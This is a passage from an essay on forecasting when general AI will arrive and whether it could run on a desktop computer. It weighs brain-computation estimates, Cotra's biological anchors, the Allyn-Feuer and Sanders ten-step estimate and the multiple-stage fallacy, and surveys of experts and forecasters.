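Byrnes thinks synapses are the wrong thing to count. He imagines that people have known for about three years how to build software as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, a much higher standard than matching skilled people. On that assumption, he gives a 75% chance that such software could run at human speed on a January 2023 gaming computer. He gives an 85% chance that it could run at a fifth of human speed or better on a gaming computer on sale in 2033.

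On speed, Byrnes argues that copying an algorithm takes much less computation than simulating the machinery that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes thousands of times as long. In another of his examples, a programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to imitate the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz console from 1990, with complete accuracy, while rougher programs ran the same games well on 25-megahertz computers. If AI researchers understood what neurons are computing, Byrnes thinks they could reduce the computing power needed by a factor of perhaps 100 in the same way, which makes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very cautious upper limit.

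More boldly, he estimated that a brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. About a tenth of the cortex seems to hold the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as grammar and general facts. He guessed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and that it had about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. That implies roughly 1 gigabyte in a tenth of the cortex, or 10 gigabytes in all of it. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes, which supports the estimate.

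Byrnes suggests that the brain uses 100 trillion synapses to store so little information because each synapse calculates as well as stores. A fact used in a thousand calculations may therefore need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex, for example, must learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a computer program can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

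Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his estimates of 75% and 85%, but the change matters for a desktop because 100 gigabytes, unlike 10, do not fit on a 24-gigabyte card. A desktop can hold the rest in its ordinary memory, which is slower. The slower speed might be acceptable if, as Byrnes thinks, most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment. His evidence is that people often need a hint before they remember something, which they would not need if they searched their whole memory with every thought.

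Several readers thought Byrnes had underestimated the memory problem. One replied that a compressed store is slower to use, because a compact network uses nearly all its parameters for every answer while a large, sparse one uses only a few. On this view, the brain's extra synapses save computation, and a network without them would need much more. The same reader noted that a graphics card reaches full speed only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's wiring is sparse, so imitating it on such a card could take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 seems to need about a tenth of the computation that the brain's language areas use for a comparable thought, so the brain's layout doesn't appear to save any. But this comparison assumes that GPT-3's output was as good as a person's thought. Another reader objected similarly that the 10-gigabyte estimate assumes a language model of 2022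 already held everything that human language ability requires.

The main objection to using Byrnes's percentages as a forecast is that nobody knows the algorithm, and he agrees. His figures assume that someone has found it, and his greatest doubt is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with enormous amounts of computing. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that a future brain-like kind of AI would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. If he is right, a lack of visible progress on such algorithms is only weak evidence that they are far off. That doesn't mean they are close, though, and seventy years without success count against this route as much as any other.

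### The genome, the cortex and learning from little data

The size of the genome also bears on how hard the algorithm might be to find. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes, or less than a tenth of a bit per neuron. An insect's genome has a few thousand bits per neuron, which Moravec thought was enough to specify each connection. The human genome is too small to do that, let alone encode knowledge of programming, so it must describe a way of growing a brain that learns.

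The genome's 750 megabytes, less than many video games take up, limit how long the recipe can be, but they don't show that it is easy to find. A twenty-character password is also short, yet guessing one at random would take longer than the age of the universe. Evolution also tested its recipe on a vast number of animals. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary details by trial and error, while others expect evolution's fine-tuning to be very hard to reproduce, and the genome's length is consistent with both views.

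The areas of the cortex that handle sight, hearing and language have broadly similar layers and cell types, which suggests that they learn in similar ways. In experiments led by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur, surgeons rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway. Cells in the ferrets' hearing cortex then came to respond to the direction of lines, as cells in the visual cortex do. If one method of learning works for everything, researchers need to discover only one algorithm rather than hundreds.

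This similarity is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that every area of the cortex does the same computation. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which has a different design. Mice also have a layered cortex but can't do science, so size or some other difference must matter a great deal. AI has already benefited from reusing one design, since the same general kind of neural network now handles text, images and sound.

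People also learn from far less data than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion word fragments, more than a thousand times as many, and later models have used trillions. The gap in computation has also grown. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, fifty times as many. If the brain's speed is at the top of Carlsmith's range, GPT-5's training took only about half as many operations as a brain performs in those thirty years.

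An optimist can take this as evidence that a much better, undiscovered way of learning exists, and a sceptic that today's methods lack something important. Both may be partly right, but counting words exaggerates the difference between children and AI systems, because children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions.

A third explanation, which Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, does not depend on an undiscovered idea. Large networks learn more from each example than small ones do. A network the size of the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but humans don't live that long, so evolution favoured a large brain that learns quickly. If so, the brain's efficiency with data comes from its 100 trillion synapses, which are too many for a desktop computer to hold. A company could still train a large network in a data centre and then compress it, but the compressed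 version might learn more slowly on the job. Slower learning would matter more for science than for routine programming, because scientists often have to work out things that nobody has written down.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used his work to estimate when companies could afford to train an AI as capable as the brain. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes her method. She started with an estimate of the computation the brain does as it runs, worked out how much computation it would take to train a neural network of that size with 2020 methods, and reduced that amount each year to allow for better algorithms. Then she calculated when someone would be able and willing to pay for the training.

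The training requirement was the most uncertain part, so Cotra used several anchors, which are guesses based on biological quantities. One was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another was the total for all animal brains in evolutionary history, most of it in nematode worms. A third used the genome as a guide to the size of the network. The rest assumed a network about the size of the brain and differed in how long each training task lasted. If the AI must plan over months, each task takes months of simulated experience, and training takes far more computation than if tasks last seconds. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors. Her median date was in the early 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

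Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reviews the accuracy of Cotra's inputs using a 2025 comparison by John Crox with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would become cheaper, even though she made her forecast before the boom in data centres. She most underestimated progress in algorithms, expecting better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, her forecast implied that effective computing power (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

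A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose the target is 10¹² times the effective computing power of the largest training run in 2020. If effective computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, companies would reach the target in about 22 years, around 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, they would reach it in about 12 years, around 2032. An error in the brain estimate has much less effect. If the requirement is a hundred times too low, the date is too early by less than four years at the slower rate and by about two at the faster one. Crox put the new figures into a later version of the model by Davidson and got a date of 2030.

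Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress on a study of image recognition, which Davidson also used for his prior. In that study, efficiency improved by about 72% a year, but she chose a lower rate because she expected broader abilities to improve more slowly. Later research found that progress is faster on harder tasks, where there is more left to improve. Cotra had said that this was the input she had studied least. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited it at the time as an example of how an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses.

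The new date of 2030 is also open to some doubt. Alexander notes that it agrees with current opinion, but that agreement doesn't test the model, and general AI had still not arrived in December 2026. The date also depends on spending continuing to grow, and 80,000 Hours doubts that this growth will last much beyond 2030. Finally, the date is for training an AI in a data centre. Cotra didn't try to forecast when one could run on a desktop, which is a separate condition.

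### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, thinks this whole approach is a mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that general AI was due as soon as engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Brains and computers use power in different ways, so the comparison can't be used to predict a date. He argues that the same is true of computation, because how much a machine needs depends on its algorithm, and the brain's figure can't tell us that amount until someone knows the algorithm. He also expected new kinds of AI to make any extrapolation from current methods irrelevant, and thought general AI would come well before the 2050s.

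In the discussion below the essay, Shulman replied that computation is a better guide than watts because it has driven so much of AI's progress. Computing power had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. The researcher Paul Christiano gave an example from chess which suggests that hardware mattered more than algorithms. A program with modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while the old algorithm on modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost.

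But Christiano also found that the answer reverses if the goal is to reach the standard of 2015, because the old programs hardly improve however much hardware they get. The simple chatbots of the 1960s, an example raised by another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, plainly couldn't compete with GPT-3 on any computer. More computing power helps only if there is an algorithm that can use it, which supports Yudkowsky, at least for abilities that no current method can reach.

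Alexander finds that no new kind of AI has replaced the one Cotra was extrapolating and that progress has been about as smooth as she assumed, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect a shorter wait than she did. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit. It argues that averaging several anchors helps only if each is a sensible estimate of the same thing, and that a method that leads to counting nematodes should have made everyone doubt the rest. It also says Cotra's model missed an important change, when companies began getting better answers by letting models compute for longer on each question. GPT-5 used only a few times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

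The change to longer computation weakens a forecast that considers only training. One reader of that essay replied that the change has a limited effect, because very long computations soon cost more than hiring a person. The limit is even tighter on a desktop, because you can't add a thousand processors to it for a difficult problem.

The objection about nematodes is weaker than it seems. Alexander reports that the very high and very low anchors roughly cancelled out, and that using only a brain-sized network trained on tasks of hours to days would have given almost the same date. That may have been luck, but correcting the growth rates moved the date by more than a decade, which suggests that the anchors were not the main problem.

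### How far to move the estimate

The safest conclusion a non-specialist can draw from the brain is that a physical system can do programming and science in a small space and on little power. This should raise the starting estimate of 3% to 6% only slightly, because Davidson's calculation already treated general AI as probably possible. Going from 80% to 100% confidence that it is possible adds only about one percentage point to his figure for 2036.

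The brain is more useful for judging the desktop requirement. Carlsmith's range for speed starts below what a gaming card can already do, so speed is no reason to rule a desktop out, but memory might be. Anyone who thinks there is a 50% chance that general AI needs a stored number for every synapse can't put the chance of a desktop being enough by 2036 above about 50%. Someone persuaded by Byrnes might say 85%.

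Either figure applies only once someone knows how to build general AI and has had a few years to make it efficient. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of that happening by 2036 should multiply each figure by 20%, which gives a 10% to 17% chance of general AI on a desktop by then. She can't estimate the 20% from the brain's synapse count or power use, because both were the same in 1956.

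## Multiplying ten steps: the estimate of under 1% by 2043

Multiplying the chance that someone builds general AI by the chance that it fits on a desktop is a two-step forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) splits a similar forecast into ten steps and arrives at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the probability between about 10% and 45%.

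The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour, including a robot body where the job needs one, and required such AI to be at work on a large scale by 2043. This standard is much harder to meet than matching people at programming and science. An AI that wrote well-cited scientific papers would not meet it if it cost too much to run.

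| Step | Probability, if the steps above it succeed | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not cause a long delay | 70% | 0.74% |
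| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not cause a long delay | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not cause a long delay | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not cause a long delay | 95% | 0.40% |

### The algorithms: 60%

The 60% is the chance that researchers find methods by which a computer can learn from the world as well as people do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at four tasks that ought to be far easier than general AI. Boston Dynamics had worked on walking robots for thirty years and still relied on hand-written control rules, while an ant walks well with 250,000 neurons. A project to simulate a nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons, had not got it to crawl or eat after a decade. Companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars and kept missing their own deadlines. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said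 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten, but seven years later there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

The paper concludes that the methods of the time lacked something fundamental that nobody could identify. One reason for optimism was that researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within ten years of starting to train networks on graphics cards, and twenty years remained until 2043.

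Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought language models were too unreliable to fill the gap. Since then, models of the same general kind have solved important open problems in mathematics and completed large programming projects. For programming and mathematics, 60% by 2043 now looks too low. The case for raising the estimate is weaker for the paper's full target, because success at proofs is little evidence of an ability to walk or drive. The four test tasks never closely resembled programming or research, but AI's trouble with rare situations on the road could well recur in science, where unusual cases matter a great deal.

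### The running cost: 16%

To estimate the running cost, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from the brain's computation, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is at least 100,000 times the figure that Carlsmith thought was probably enough. The complexity of neurons accounts for a factor of about 1,000. In a 2021 study, Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of one neuron from the cortex. Another factor of 100 comes from counting a calculation every time a neuron could fire, about 100 times a second, instead of only when it does.

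An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Matching the brain would therefore take 100,000 to a million chips, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at the paper's assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour. To get below $25 an hour with room for other expenses, the cost must fall about 100,000-fold.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect better chips to cut the cost of computing by only a factor of 10 to 100. Computing per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year, or 38-fold over fifteen years, and chip makers forecast slower gains. The cost of electricity is even harder to reduce. A million H100s use about $100,000 of electricity an hour, and physics limits how little energy a transistor can use. The rest of the saving must come from software that needs at most a thousandth of the brain's computation.

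Nobody knows how much computation general AI will need, so the paper spreads its probability evenly over ten possibilities. They run from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more, in tenfold steps, and each gets 10%. Better chips make more of the ten affordable:

| Improvement in chips | Its probability | Chance that general AI is then affordable | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | About 0% | 0.0% |
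| 10-fold | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 100-fold | 40% | 20% | 8.0% |
| 1,000-fold | 6% | 30% | 1.8% |
| 10,000-fold or more | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |

The contributions add up to 15.6%, which the paper rounds to 16%. This number depends heavily on the brain estimate. Moving all ten possibilities down 100,000-fold, so that they centre near Carlsmith's figure, raises it to about 66%. The joint probability still reaches only 1.6%, because the 66% is multiplied by the probabilities of the other nine steps.

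In an online discussion of the paper, one reader tested the brain estimate against driving. If driving uses 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that driving takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, yet self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴. Sanders thought this was an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his figure, because the cars still did much worse than people in unfamiliar cities and odd situations.

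Evidence from 2026 also suggests that 16% is too low. If chips improve 1.5-fold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, they will improve about 440-fold in fifteen years instead of 38-fold, which raises the probability of this step to between 20% and 30%. Including software improvements, they expect costs to fall fourfold a year. At that rate, an AI that cost $2.5 million an hour in 2030 would cost less than $25 an hour by 2039. But this saving can begin only when some system, however expensive, can do the work, and nobody knows when that will be.

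The 46% for expanding the supply of chips and electricity also looks low. According to Epoch AI data cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. If that continued, capacity would grow a thousandfold in under six years.

### Why ten steps give such a small number

If ten steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%. At 80% each the result is about 11%, and at 70% it is about 3%. Ten steps at 58% each would give the paper's 0.4%, and they would have to average 79% to reach even 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any method like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds".

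A low product isn't a mistake in itself. If ten doubtful things must all happen, the outcome really is improbable. The chance that both A and B happen is

*P*(A and B) = *P*(A) × *P*(B, given A)

and the errors usually come from the last term. Suppose general AI needs both cheap chips and plentiful electricity, and each has a 50% chance. If they are unrelated, the chance of getting both is 25%. If both depend entirely on whether investors keep spending, either one guarantees the other, and the chance of both is 50%. With a weaker link, where the first raises the chance of the second to 80%, the answer is 40%.

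If ten unrelated steps each have a 70% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 3%. But if success at the first step raises the chance of each of the others to 95%, the chance that all ten succeed is about 44%.

Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates the error with the case of Sally Clark, a British woman whose two baby sons died unexpectedly about a year apart. At her murder trial, a medical witness took the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers as 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But brothers share genes and a home, so a second natural death is more likely after a first.

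A forecaster who knows the rule can still break it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made about 2% overall, and Trump won. A likely explanation, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed about Trump in 2015, when he should have used what he would believe if Trump survived the earlier ones.

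Reluctance to give high probabilities makes the problem worse. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that by late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Both numbers might have sounded overconfident, but a forecaster who refuses to go that high can push any probability towards zero by adding steps.

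### Do the ten steps fit the problem?

Several readers objected that the steps overlap. One asked what it means to have "the algorithms", since a crude method with vast computing power can often match a clever method with little computing power. Sanders replied that he meant methods that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. But the paper has separate steps for learning time and computing cost, so the same difficulty may lower the final estimate more than once.

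The reader also objected that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Five independent quantities have only a 1 in 32 chance of all being above average, but their total has a 1 in 2 chance. Sanders answered that each probability already assumes success at the earlier steps. The paper's calculation of running cost does allow better software to compensate for weaker chips, but the paper makes less allowance for other trade-offs, such as very capable software compensating for crude robots.

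Whether the probabilities are truly conditional is harder to settle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did adjust them for a world close to AGI, which they assumed would build chip factories much faster than today's and be more likely to regulate AI or go to war over it. But some of their estimates still seem to be based on today's world. Their figure for war depends largely on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, yet the earlier steps already assume that chip production has grown enormously, probably in many countries. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the figure might be too pessimistic.

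Half of the steps are about avoiding delays, but none covers events that could speed AI up. One reader proposed three: a race between countries, key discoveries by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Suppose each has a 5% chance of producing AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise not arrive by then. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the total is about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher estimates.

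The 5% figures are guesses too, and a list of alternative routes can mislead in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that slightly overestimating many routes inflates the total. Ten independent routes at 5% each give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, but if the true figure is 1% each, that chance is only about 10%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their method by applying it to 2100, where it gives 41%, so it doesn't always produce a tiny number. They attribute the low figure for 2043 to the short deadline. But for 2100 they drop the learning step and put chip production at 99%, which leaves fewer doubtful numbers to multiply.

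### The same steps for programming and science

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to set any step they consider unnecessary to 100%. Programming and the thinking part of science need no robots, and running one copy of a general AI on one desktop needs no expansion of chip production. Removing those two steps raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1.4%. The learning step assumes that many jobs take decades of real-world practice. An AI chef, for example, would have to bake one soufflé after another. Such practice matters less for programs and proofs, which a computer can check quickly. Removing the learning step also raises the estimate to 3.6%.

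That is still the chance of AI at $25 an hour by 2043. By 2036, a gaming card should reach about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, enough for only the lowest of the paper's ten possibilities. The running-cost step then falls to 10%, and the product to about 2%. If the possibilities are centred near Carlsmith's estimate instead, the step rises to 60% and the product to about 14%. Both results ignore the desktop's limited memory and keep the paper's 60% for algorithms despite the earlier deadline. They differ sixfold only because they use different estimates of how much computation the brain does.

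### When to split a forecast into steps

Splitting a forecast into steps works well when every step has good records. An online shop may know what share of its visitors open a product page and what share of those people buy. Multiplying the two gives a sound forecast of sales, because the shop measured the second rate among people who had already opened a product page.

General AI has no such records, so a forecaster should use few steps and consider whether general AI could arrive without each one. If two steps share a cause or can compensate for each other, it's safer to estimate them together, as the paper does for chips and software. Before estimating the probability of a later step, she should write down what the world would be like if all the earlier ones had succeeded. She should also look as hard for events that could speed up progress as for events that could delay it.

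Splitting the same question differently also helps. One of the paper's readers used only two steps: strong pressure to build AGI, and success given that pressure. Sanders put the first at 100%, and the reader thought less than 10% was hard to justify for the second. Multiplying them gives at least 10%, or 25 times the paper's answer. When two splits disagree by that much, at least one contains a badly wrong number, and the forecaster should look for it before relying on either.

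## Asking experts and forecasters: their numbers and their record

Someone who doesn't trust herself to choose ten probabilities can ask people who know more about AI or who forecast well. The old predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined were mostly single dates from whoever happened to publish one. In newer surveys, hundreds or thousands of people answer the same question with probabilities. Many forecasters have also made short-range predictions about AI whose deadlines have now passed, so a non-specialist can check how accurate they were.

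### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and answers common criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The respondents are researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences. The 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal, and had 2,778 respondents.

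For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts found email addresses for 92% of the authors. In a pilot study, it then offered payment to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 15% answered at least one question.

The surveys asked about two milestones, and different people answered each question. These are the years by which the combined forecast reached 50%:

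| Survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The experts' date for every task hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the year that included the launch of ChatGPT. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a smaller poll from 2011, run by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, that already had a median of 2050 for human-level AI. So the experts' date moved only about three years earlier over twelve years of progress, though the people and the wording had changed.

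A 15% response rate leaves room for bias. One reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI's dangers had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues raise a related concern, that surveys like this may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts checked for such effects and found that most groups responded at similar rates, although authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average. The check covered only traits that AI Impacts could look up, such as seniority, so it doesn't show whether the people who didn't respond hold different views.

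Respondents who gave a ten-year probability of machines being better than people at every task averaged 18%. If, for example, the 85% of researchers who didn't respond would have averaged 10%, the average for all the researchers would be 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 10%, or about 11%.

### How the wording changes the answer

The 2023 dates for two nearly identical events were almost seventy years apart. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

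Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may well have made full automation seem further off.

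The published dates come from fitted curves, which hide what people wrote. The raw answers from 2023 appear in a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Half the respondents gave their probability that the milestone would arrive within ten years:

| Chance within ten years of October 2023 | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
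| Every task | 0% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Every occupation | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% |

At least half of those who answered about occupations put the chance of full automation by 2033 at 0%. Few can have meant that it was strictly impossible, so 0% probably meant "too unlikely to think about".

The other half of the respondents gave years instead. For every task, the median answers were 5 years until a 10% chance and 20 years until a 50% chance. A straight line between those points gives about 23% at ten years, more than twice the 10% that people gave when asked for the probability directly. So a typical AI researcher in 2023 put the ten-year probability of nearly the same event at 0%, 10% or 23%, depending on the wording.

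The estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts takes the mean probability for each year, which gives a minority of confident optimists a lot of influence over the early dates. The median doesn't depend on how extreme their answers are. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is sensitive to very low probabilities. If one expert says 1% and another 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, but the third method gives 1%. Adamczewski couldn't apply it to the survey because so many people had given probabilities of practically 0% or 100% that the result would have been 0% or 100% too.

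He prefers to merge the two milestones and use the median, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, but he is much surer that any summary should show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and a quarter gave more than 60%. He also found that reports of the survey had quoted the date for tasks far more often than the much later date for occupations, so someone who knows the survey only from the news has probably seen only the earlier date.

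The original curves still give a probability for December 2036. The curve for all tasks passes 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, so it is a little under 30% at the end of 2036. About 10 points of that were for dates up to 2027, nearly all of which have passed without success. Ruling out those dates leaves roughly 21%. The curve for all occupations reaches 10% only in 2037.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. By then, at least one of the forecasts, about mathematics, was already out of date. The paper's subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

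### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as made up of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with members of the public for comparison. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political and economic events. Asking the same people repeatedly shows whether they have changed their minds, which is hard to tell from the AI Impacts surveys because each uses a new sample.

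Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

Multiplying gives a rough probability by the end of 2039:

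0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

The figure for the end of 2036 must be lower. If the chance is spread evenly from the date of the survey to the end of 2039, about 78% of it falls by December 2036, which gives 16%. If each year's chance rises steadily from near zero, the figure is 12%.

This calculation is rough because the 80% and the 25% are separate medians, and they may belong to different people. Three invented experts show the problem:

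| | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if it comes before 2100 | By 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Expert B | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Expert C | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 20%, but the median of the three experts' forecasts is 12.5%, and their mean is about 26%. With other invented experts, the error could go the other way. We can't tell its size or direction without the individual answers, so the estimate of 12% to 16% for December 2036 could easily be several points too high or too low.

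The main text and the footnote define AGI differently, which adds more doubt. The footnote's "top human performance" is a harder standard than the 90th percentile, so if panellists had the footnote in mind, they would presumably have given earlier dates for the version in the text. But the footnote is also easier in that it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in each occupation separately, so the net effect on their dates is unclear.

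The institute asked the panel for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, not the probability that AGI will arrive. Experts can be slow to agree, as the argument over "sparks" of general intelligence showed, so agreement might come years after the software does. It might also come too early, if an impressive product persuades panellists before it has met every condition.

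An earlier LEAP question caused worse confusion. The institute asked what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability of the scenario. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that someone can be certain that 23% of a panel will hold a view and also certain that the view is wrong. The institute accepted the point and restated the result in the original question's terms. The AGI question is less open to this confusion because it asks for a probability, but that probability is still about opinions.

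### Other groups, other numbers

In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030. Other superforecasters' answers in 2026 suggest a much higher figure, about 11% by the end of 2030, if we assume a constant yearly chance that fits their 80% before 2100 and median of 2047. The definitions differ and the constant chance is a simplification, but such a large change in four years is hard to explain by wording alone. It also suggests that people who are good at forecasting elections and wars may still have to revise their forecasts about AI.

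Members of Metaculus revise their forecasts continually, and anyone can look up the latest date for general AI. The conditions a system must meet to count as general AI matter more than the date. The main question requires one system that can hold up under hostile questioning in a long conversation, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions. Assembling the car requires robotics, so the Metaculus date should be later than one for programming and science alone. But a system could pass all four tests in a data centre without being able to do original research. A second question, about "weakly general" AI, leaves out the model car and has much easier tests, so its date is of little use for estimating when general AI will arrive.

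People who volunteer for a survey about AI often already have strong views on it. The clearest example is a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyse the results. The 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on the social network X. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their opinions were typical of people who work on AI safety, with three quarters giving more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

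Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. When AI Impacts used the same definition a little over a year earlier, the comparable date was 2047. Most of that 17-year difference probably comes from who was surveyed. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on AI safety and to read a newsletter about it, so their agreement with one another isn't independent evidence. Their answers still deserve some weight, because they may have considered the question more carefully than a conference author who gave it a few minutes for $50.

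Forecasts kept changing after the LEAP survey closed in May. In November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The LEAP figures therefore don't reflect anything the panel has learned since May, including from the autumn's results in mathematics.

### How the forecasts turned out

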